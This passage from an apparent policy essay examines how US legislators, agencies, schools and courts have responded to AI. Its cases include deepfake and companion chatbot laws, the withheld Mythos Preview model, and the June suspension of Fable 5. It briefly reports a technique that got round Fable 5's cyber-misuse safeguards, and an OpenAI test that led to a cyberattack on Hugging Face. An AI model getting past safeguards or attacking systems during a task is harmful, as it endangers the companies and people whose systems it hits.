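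Legislators in states with no AI laws yet were more likely to engage, so a small amount of information may have the most effect where the subject is new. Legislators in well-staffed legislatures were also more likely to engage, though they already have the most access to information. A story about a wrongful arrest may therefore not reach the part-time legislators who would learn the most from it.

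The experiment's date matters most to the case for early release, because Schiff and Schiff got legislators to pay attention to AI with a short email when almost none of their constituents had used a capable chatbot. Lawmakers evidently didn't need hands-on use, their own or the public's, to take some interest. But the experiment didn't compare the email with hands-on use, which might have worked much better. It also measured only the mildest form of attention. A staff member can click on a link in a second, and the published results don't show whether anyone who clicked later sponsored a bill.

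### Testing hands-on use by lawmakers

No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen legislators hands-on experience of AI and then followed what they did. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. A parliament or university could offer one randomly chosen group of legislators a two-hour session using a current model themselves, for example to draft a speech, look for flaws in software or clone their own voice. A second group would watch an expert do the same things, and a third would get no session until later. The researchers would then record when each legislator first spoke about AI, sponsored a bill on it and voted for one.

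The group that only watches is essential, because it would show whether a private demonstration prepares lawmakers just as well.

The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose that 15% of legislators would normally sponsor an AI bill in a given year, and that a hands-on session raised this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900 legislators

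Three groups would include more than a third of all US state legislators. And if only a third of those invited came, the invitation would raise sponsorship by less than two points, and each group would need about 7,500 people, which is more than the total number of state legislators.

Randomising the date of the session would help. The organisers would find legislators willing to attend, then draw lots to decide who comes before the legislature meets and who comes after it has adjourned. Nearly everyone would attend, and nobody would be denied a session. While the legislature sat, the later group would show what the earlier group would have done without the session, which the dates of real laws can't show. Speeches and written questions are more common than bills, so a study that measured them would need fewer legislators. The result would apply only to legislators interested enough to sign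 up, but if Kingdon was right that personal experience mostly strengthens existing concerns, those are the legislators the session should affect.

Axelsson (2026) reports a field experiment in which local politicians in six Western countries received different invitations to a webinar on climate solutions. They were more interested when the invitation came from a climate scientist or emphasised short-term effects. Telling them about local opinion on climate made them more likely to follow what the public wanted. Researchers could run a version for AI by telling randomly chosen legislators how many of their constituents use chatbots, or how many want stricter rules, and measuring which figure they respond to.

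None of these designs would show whether public use of AI leads lawmakers to act, which the argument for early release mostly depends on. To test that, researchers would have to vary use itself, for example by offering free subscriptions and training in some electoral districts a year before others and comparing what their representatives did. Such a trial would have been most useful in 2022. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so it could now measure only the effect of somewhat more use, or of better models, on legislators who have been hearing about AI for years.

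## Responses to public harm, to a withheld model and to a public release

No government has randomly assigned access to AI, but some capabilities have reached the public in very different ways. Americans could use sexual deepfake tools, and later companion chatbots, for years before most legislators acted on either, and both did serious harm in that time. By contrast, in April 2026 officials reacted immediately to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software security flaws. Over the next three months, the US government also restricted two newer models before anyone had reported harm from them.

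The table covers American responses only. The months run from public access or, for Mythos Preview, from its announcement.

| Capability | Public access | Harm before the first act | First official act | Binding rule in force | Months to first act | Months to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | Yes | Bill in the US Senate, December 2018 | Virginia, July 2019; Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 12 | 19 (Virginia), 89 (federal) |
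| Companion chatbots (Character.AI) | September 2022 | Deaths alleged in lawsuits | Texas investigation, December 2024 | New York, November 2025; California's SB 243, January 2026 | 27 | 38 (New York), 40 (California) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | None reported | Meeting with bank chiefs, 7 April 2026 | None | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None reported | Commerce Department letter, 12 June 2026 | The same letter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
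| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | None reported | Request to limit the release, by 26 June 2026 | None | −0.4 | – |

The slow cases mostly involve legislatures and harm to private individuals, while the fast ones involve a president's administration and national security, so the last two columns do not show that institutions respond faster when the public has little or no access. Congress, which took 89 months to act on sexual deepfakes, has passed no law on frontier models in the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An agency with existing powers can also move quickly against a popular product, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023.

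### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with machine learning. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which software had put actresses' faces on other women's bodies, and within weeks a free app let other people make them. Reddit banned the videos in February 2018. Sharing such fakes became a crime in Virginia in July 2019, and some other states also passed laws, but Congress passed no comparable law for almost six more years.

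Users of these tools were rarely harmed by them, and most victims were women who had never used the software. Using the tools caused the harm, but the demand for a law came from people who were exposed to them in other ways.

By 2023 some apps could produce a fake nude from just an ordinary photograph. That October, girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas learned that boys had made such pictures of them, and two of the girls campaigned with their mothers for a federal law. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift got tens of millions of views on X. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act that June. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 the following April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban on publishing such images took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a process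 for removing reported images within 48 hours.

Trump signed the federal law 89 months after the first tools appeared, but only 11 months after Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill. For the EU's rules on general-purpose models, by contrast, about 80% of the wait came after the proposal. An earlier US bill might therefore have helped American victims. But members of Congress had introduced deepfake bills since 2018 without passing them, so a lack of proposals can't fully explain the delay.

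Legislating had become much easier politically by 2024. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress could extend a familiar offence to fakes. Copyright law offered a model for removing material on request. Free-speech groups warned that people could use removal requests against lawful material, but very few members of Congress were willing to vote against the bill. In Kingdon's terms, a solution and political will were both available when the school cases drew attention to the problem.

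### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character in long personal conversations. Character.AI publicly released a popular companion chatbot service in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families later filed lawsuits, including the parents of a 16-year-old in California, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's use of ChatGPT.

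State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in California in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October. Under the law, companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

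The 40 months from Character.AI's launch to the start of these duties divide up as follows:

25 (launch to first lawsuit) + 3 (lawsuit to bill) + 9 (bill to signature) + 3 (signature to application) = 40

Millions of people used companion chatbots during those first 25 months, but no American legislature passed a law on them. After Garcia sued, a bill appeared within three months.

Officials did not always wait for a death before acting. In February 2023, 20 months before Garcia's lawsuit, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. The authority relied on existing law, as it did with ChatGPT a few weeks later.

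Other American states soon followed California and New York. Brennen reports that state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026 and had enacted 14 by 1 July. Most of these laws build on the two from 2025 and include warnings that the chatbot isn't human and duties concerning self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in six of the states that enacted them, and Republicans did in eight. The parties differed mainly over children's access, and Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental supervision.

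### What moved the legislators

Use seems to have mattered mostly because it led to harm. In both cases, years of growing use brought little or no legislation. Harm alone wasn't enough either, since deepfakes had been hurting women for almost six years when the New Jersey and Texas cases became public. The difference was that some victims were now schoolchildren, and their parents were willing to speak in public.

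The reason the parents were effective is less clear. In Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, state legislators were hardly more interested in a story about a victim than in a fact sheet, so the emotional force of a story may not be the main reason. But Garcia and other parents also testified, gave interviews, kept coming back and supported particular bills. Legislators can ignore an email without anyone noticing, but if they vote against a bill that a bereaved mother supports, they do so publicly.

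Families also wanted a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243.

The spread of the state laws also suggests causes other than local harm, since it's unlikely that all 14 states had a well-known death of their own. Their legislators could read about the cases in Florida and California and copy a law another state had already passed. Federal policy also gave them a reason to choose this subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, but listed child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks companion chatbots would have attracted a lot of attention anyway, which seems right given the number of bills.

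Many people have probably had an algorithm reject their job application or insurance claim, but few find out, so they have little reason to organise. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, the same year that companion chatbot laws spread to both Republican and Democratic states. Many people are exposed to each technology, but only the chatbot cases have identifiable victims whose families can testify.

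Looking only at cases that ended in a law can overstate the effect of whatever they have in common. Parents of children killed in school shootings have also organised for decades, usually without getting the federal laws they wanted. Families probably get results mainly when a modest solution exists and no large group of voters opposes it.

### A model the public could not use

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the company's tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had something similar. Kutler and Weldon (2026),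 in *Anthropic's Mythos*, report that the partners included Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, and that more than 40 other organisations got access.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to the Treasury and warned them about the model. Five chief executives attended, including those of Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. This was among the fastest official responses to AI, though the public had not used the model.

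The reaction was somewhat less sudden than it looks from the dates. Anthropic had privately briefed senior officials before the announcement and consulted the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for a meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The actual response time began with the first briefing, whose date isn't public.

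The meeting also led to no rules, written record or public statement, according to the Yale journal's article. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), and the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman discussed it in a speech on 1 May. But the banks left without knowing what they now had to do. If one of them later suffered an attack, its shareholders or a regulator could argue that it had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and there would be no record of what the warning was.

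British officials noticed Mythos quickly as well. Kutler and Weldon report that by 16 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, was saying that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". But at the end of May he said that British banks still hadn't worked out how to get access. Bailey thought the risk was too international for each country to handle alone. In the United States, Bowman reported that banks of all sizes were worried about access.

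This is a drawback of restricted release. Officials can learn from a briefing that banks are at risk, but a bank needs the model, or something like it, to find the flaws in its own systems. In Britain, the risk drew attention within days, but seven weeks later preparation was still held up by a lack of hands-on use. However, the model was mainly needed by a few hundred security engineers, who could be given access without a public release.

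In late April, newspapers reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the model's users, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reported reasons. Anthropic denied the shortage and said it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials had also been negotiating access for federal agencies since at least mid-April, even while the Pentagon was trying to blacklist the company in a separate dispute, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

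### An order that nearly failed

Turning this concern into a formal policy took eight weeks and almost didn't happen. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next day. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way, Trump called it off. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary checks would turn into compulsory licences and let China catch up.

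Others pushed in the opposite direction. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked the president to require testing of advanced models. Bessent and others in the administration reportedly wanted the order signed.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's own computer systems and 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. Under the framework, the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss allowed 90 days. The order also states that nothing in this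 part authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

### The June suspension

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

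The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had discovered it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* quotes him as saying he found it hard to see how Anthropic could call it minor. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the technique gave users nothing dangerous that they couldn't get elsewhere, and later reported that eight weaker models had matched the most worrying result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others could check it because several of the eight models were on the market.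 The government published no evidence for its view.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, whose researchers had written a report on the problem. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts but also refused more harmless requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks itself, help with standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

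The suspension is the only binding federal restriction among the 2026 cases, and it came three days after a public release. The launch made the finding behind the suspension urgent, since officials could have waited for a repair if only a few vetted partners had been using Fable. A supporter of early release could see this as evidence that institutions act when the public gets a tool, but three days of use can't have taught the Commerce Department much. The information came from expert testers at a company already working with Anthropic, and they might well have found the same thing without a public launch.

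The order also hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and the halt cut that work short, a security adviser told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). Allied governments lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier had insisted that no company should be able to switch off AI that American forces depend on.

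### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

The government intervened before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. OpenAI showed officials the model and its release plans in advance, and they asked it to begin with a small group. On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to customers whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had to clear these customers first. There were about 20 of them, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and the model went on general sale on 9 July.

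OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Commerce had just taken a competitor's best model off the market. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of process permanent because it keeps the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said working with the government on a gradual rollout was consistent with iterative deployment, though not the best form of it.

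Altman's remark stretches the idea considerably. In the preview of Sol, about 20 organisations and a government laboratory did the learning instead of society at large, and the public got the model after officials had finished with it. This may prepare institutions well for cybersecurity, where the relevant knowledge is technical, but it would not have shown anyone how teenagers would talk to the model.

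### From deregulation to a task force

These interventions reversed the policy that the Trump administration had followed since revoking Biden's order in January 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos. Rinehart (2026) agrees in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, and quotes someone from the national security world as saying that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". That is an exaggeration, because many witnesses testified about AI in Congress in 2023, but it may fairly describe the lack of urgency among the officials that person worked with.

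When Sol went on sale in July, there were still no binding standards for releasing such models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. In August the White House shared an outline of its voluntary framework with a handful of companies but didn't publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

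In late September, Trump met the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which they would in effect police themselves. On 4 October, almost exactly six months after the Mythos announcement, he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it, with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump announced no specific actions and did not explain what powers it would have.

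The administration issued a binding order 66 days after a private warning, but after six months it had a coordinating body with undefined powers and a framework that the public couldn't read.

### Whether earlier public use had prepared officials

Mythos Preview is good evidence that officials can pay serious attention to a capability that the public has never tried. Collingridge's reasoning implies that officials should learn more from wide use than from a demonstration, but here a company's private account of its own tests was enough to get the Treasury Secretary and the Fed chair to meet with the bankers. No users had complained, and there had been no disaster of the kind Birkland studied, although the model did show that one was possible.

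Defenders of early release can reasonably reply that public use had already prepared officials to act. By April 2026, Americans had been using chatbots for more than three years. Bessent and the bankers knew what a language model was, and they had reason to believe Anthropic because its public products worked. An unknown company that told the Treasury in 2021 that its text generator could break into every major operating system would probably have taken longer to get a meeting. The laboratory that tested GPT-5.6 Sol also began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up a year after ChatGPT's launch.

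This reply is plausible, but the Trump administration's record before April 2026 counts against it. The administration removed the reporting duty it had inherited and resisted new rules while the number of users grew towards a billion. Public use may have left officials better informed, but that knowledge had no visible effect on this part of federal policy for more than a year, whereas a single withheld model then changed the policy within two months.

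Officials also acted fast on cybersecurity a year and a half before ChatGPT launched. In May 2021 criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, and within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration issued its first binding security directive for pipelines. Banks and their supervisors had planned for cyberattacks for many years, so when Anthropic described Mythos, they could treat it as a worse version of a danger they already managed. The AI expertise they had gained from using chatbots may have mattered little.

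Earlier public use most likely helped indirectly, by giving AI companies credibility and by contributing to the creation of an institute that could test models. It probably wasn't necessary for the first reaction. This conclusion applies best to dangers that a powerful agency is already responsible for. No official had a comparable responsibility for lonely teenagers talking to chatbots, so a private briefing on Character.AI in 2022 would have had no obvious recipient.

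Withholding a model also leaves officials dependent on the developer for their facts. The basis for the April warning remains undocumented, which the Yale journal's article criticizes, so the banks could not judge the warning for themselves. A company could exaggerate a danger to advertise its product or to encourage rules that suit it. Public release lets many more people check a company's claims, though it doesn't solve this problem completely. Independent testers with guaranteed access could do much of this checking too.

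Researchers could test the reply by comparing the date when each country's central bank first warned about Mythos with Microsoft's estimate of AI use in that country, allowing for income and the size of the financial sector. Anthropic's announcement reached every central bank on the same day, and almost none of them had access to the model. If public use prepares officials, central banks should have responded sooner in countries where more people already used chatbots. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

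Activity in Congress suggests that AI harms and warnings can draw lawmakers' attention even when ordinary users play no direct part. In July 2026 a test that OpenAI was running led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September Senator Josh Hawley was planning an investigation and had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, LaCasse reports. Senators from both parties were also negotiating a safety bill, which sources attributed mainly to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned about human extinction.

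Voters may still affect how long that attention lasts. Representative Bill Foster, who wants a special House committee on AI, said the subject is consistently among the top issues voters raise with him. This claim supports his own proposal, but if he is right, members of Congress have a reason to keep paying attention to AI after news of a particular incident fades. Public use of AI tools could be one reason voters raise the subject, along with others such as data centres and job losses.

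### Emergency orders and statutes

The June letter took effect on the day it arrived, while the Take It Down Act was signed 11 months after it was introduced. A government facing an immediate danger can't wait for Congress to pass a law. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the letter set no rule for the next model. Developers had to look at what had happened to Anthropic and infer what the government wanted.

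Executive policy is also easy to undo. A telephone call stopped the May signing, and Trump could presumably dissolve his task force with another social media post. Repealing the Take It Down Act would require majorities in both chambers of Congress, which seems unlikely after a vote of 409 to 2. State laws are less secure than federal ones because Congress can override them, though those that protect children have the best chance of surviving.

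Passing a law doesn't guarantee prompt action, however. Newsom signed two more California bills in September 2026. LaCasse reports that one gives a state agency until January 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and the other gives it until January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors. These measures could be useful for decades, but they would not have helped with Fable 5.

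The responses differ at least as much in openness. Anyone can read the Take It Down Act, look up who voted for it and challenge it in court. The order of 2 June is also public, but the tests it calls for are classified, the framework is unpublished and the Commerce letter gave no detailed reasons. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government favour some companies over others. According to another essay in Just Security, even the voluntary framework could give the government lasting control over the market. The 30 days cover only the period before a model goes to other trusted partners. Nothing limits how long those partners may have it before the public does.

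Publishing the details of a software flaw before hospitals and banks have repaired it would help attackers. This is a legitimate reason to withhold technical findings for a time, but a weak reason to hide the standard a model has to meet or who decides whether it has met it.

Both companies objected to the process but accepted a role for the government. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statute, and OpenAI asked for a repeatable procedure. Both companies have commercial reasons to want predictable rules, but so do their customers. Before the suspension, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that large firms and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use the newest models if they can't tell whether doing so exposes them to serious risks. After the June order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country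 dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

Congress could combine speed with openness by deciding in advance when an agency may halt a model, what evidence it needs, and how soon it must explain its decision to a court. Writing such a law takes time that officials don't have in an emergency. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration spent two years revising directives it had issued in a hurry.

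## How schools, courts, journals and employers responded

The officials who reacted to Mythos Preview had not used it, whereas schools, courts, journals and employers learned about chatbots from their own pupils, lawyers, authors and staff, who started using ChatGPT soon after its launch, often without asking. If hands-on use speeds up institutional responses anywhere, it should do so in these institutions.

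The table shows one early and well-known rule of each kind.

| Organisation | First visible problem | First rule | Weeks after ChatGPT's launch | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools | Fear of cheating, December 2022 | ChatGPT blocked on school networks, January 2023 | 5 | Block lifted, May 2023; new ban for younger pupils, September 2026 |
| The journal *Science* | Papers naming ChatGPT as an author, by January 2023 | AI-written text banned, January 2023 | 8 | Allowed with disclosure, November 2023 |
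| Samsung | Engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, March 2023 | Chatbots banned on company devices, May 2023 | 22 | In-house model announced, November 2023 |
| A federal court in Texas | Invented cases in a New York lawsuit, March 2023 | One judge requires lawyers to certify that they checked AI-written text, May 2023 | 26 | Florida's state courts adopt a checking rule, May 2026 |

All four responses came before China's measures on generative AI took effect in week 37 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in week 139.

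### Schools and universities

Teachers and parents noticed ChatGPT almost at once. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023, *ChatGPT in education*) collected 247,484 tweets about the chatbot and education from the four months after its launch, and cheating was among the main worries. New York City, the largest American school district, blocked the site in the first week of January 2023 (Klein, 2023, *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it, according to Education Week.

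New York City's block on ChatGPT in schools was limited. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, the schools chancellor, David Banks, explained that ChatGPT was on a list of restricted sites with YouTube and Netflix, and that schools could ask for access. Pupils could still use it on their phones at home, where they do their homework, so the block could do little about the cheating that had prompted it.

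Banks lifted the restriction on ChatGPT after four and a half months, on 18 May 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the tool's potential, and promised teachers resources and examples. But New York City Public Schools (2026) didn't release its first guidance on AI until 24 March 2026. Some schools wrote their own policies while they waited (Chalkbeat, *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*).

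Parents and teachers thought the new guidance was far too weak. The city received nearly 6,500 comments, Chalkbeat reported, and more than half of the City Council backed a moratorium. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city announced a one-year ban on pupils' use of generative AI through eighth grade, with limited use allowed in high school. The ban affects about 600,000 children, or two thirds of the city's pupils, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. Los Angeles barred all its students from using AI tools for the school year while it reviews its policies, according to Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*.

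New York has therefore restricted, encouraged and banned AI in less than four years. The second ban may be better judged than the first, because it followed months of argument about children's data, well-being and learning rather than a few weeks of alarm. But officials still lacked basic information about AI in schools, even though pupils and teachers had been using it for more than three years. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reported that officials at a council hearing in June 2026 struggled to say how many schools were using AI products, or which ones. Schools mostly buy their own software, and the city doesn't always keep track. In September the city said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not said which, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

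Most districts took longer than New York to make any rule. In autumn 2023, 5% of districts had a policy on AI for students and another 31% were writing one, according to a survey by the research institute RAND, described in CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* found that 18% of teachers used AI for teaching at the time. By 2025, 53% of core-subject teachers did so, and 54% of students used AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026).

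Policies have since spread quickly. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, gives these shares of districts:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some guidelines on generative AI | 57% | 79% |
| A new policy specifically on AI | 19% | 38% |
| Training for teaching staff on AI tools | 51% | 70% |
| AI banned | 1% | 1% |

The rise from RAND's 5% to CoSN's 79% is partly due to differences between the surveys. RAND asked a nationally representative panel about AI policies for students, while CoSN emailed technology leaders and counted any existing policy that a district had updated to cover AI. Leaders with a policy to report were probably more likely to answer.

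Teachers gave a very different picture in the same weeks of early 2026. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers, in which 82% had received no formal guidance on using AI in their work and 34% had received no guidance of any kind. The two surveys can both be right, because a district can forbid pupils to hand in AI-written essays without telling teachers whether they may use AI to mark them. But many policies also seem not to reach the classroom, or not to help when they do. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Stanford's AI Index, which also found that half of schools had no policy.

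EdSurge's *Study* sorted the published policies of 122 districts and schools by how much AI use they allow. The largest group, 44.3%, allowed pupils to use AI only with the teacher's permission. This leaves the decision to teachers, most of whom have had no formal guidance.

Some of the districts in the CoSN figures were reacting to state governments rather than to their own pupils. At least seven states require districts to have an AI policy, Langreo reports, and Ohio set a deadline of July 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Other schools wait for the state before acting. An assistant principal in Streator, Illinois, told Langreo that his school would rather wait for guidance than write a full policy and then have to start again. Ogburn expected the institutions closest to a technology to adjust first, but these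 schools are waiting for state governments, which are further from the technology than they are.

Money and staff also affect how schools respond. RAND found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts (Education Week, 2025). Pupils in poor districts can also open ChatGPT on a phone, so a lack of exposure probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

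Universities followed a similar course. Sciences Po in Paris banned undisclosed use of ChatGPT in January 2023, and by July the 24 British universities in the Russell Group had agreed on principles that support teaching students to use AI well. In its 2025 survey, EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, found that 39% of institutions had an acceptable-use policy covering AI, up from 23% a year earlier. Restrictions have returned here too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Berkeley Law now bars AI for most coursework.

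### Courts

In March 2023 two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 on 22 June. He didn't need a new rule, because American lawyers already had a duty to check that the law they cite exists.

On 30 May 2023, after news broke of the fake citations in *Mata v. Avianca* but before Judge Castel's decision in that case, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Other judges issued their own orders, and a few banned AI from filings altogether. In November 2023, the federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate for all its cases and asked for comments, but it dropped the idea in June 2024. Formal rules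 for whole court systems have come much later. Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules in May 2026 so that every filing must verify that its legal authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

*Mata* was a clear warning to lawyers, but the publicity did not stop others from making the same mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that it would "inoculate" them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI.

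| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | – |
| About 6 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first count comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the second from Charlotin and the third from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company. About 90% of the first 712 dated from 2025, or fewer than two a day. The pace was much higher in 2026 but seems to have stopped rising. Rules and fines may be starting to work, or judges may have stopped writing about every case. The daily figures are rough because Charlotin adds older decisions when he finds them.

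The total doesn't measure how often people who use AI make this mistake, because AI use has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings have grown faster than the number of decisions, lawyers may have become more careful on average. The database also leaves out every invented case that nobody caught. A barrister's separate list for Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

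UNC Law Library reports that about 60% of the 1,058 American cases recorded by June 2026 involved people representing themselves. Many of them have probably never heard of *Mata*, and a judge's standing order is a poor way to reach them. The other 40%, more than 400 cases, involved lawyers, who had every reason to know better. Among the database's entries for late April and early May 2026, most people without a lawyer got a warning, while fines for lawyers ranged from $1,000 to about $17,000. Georgia's highest court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order that contained invented cases. By then, judges and arbitrators had also started to make the mistake.

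### Scientific journals

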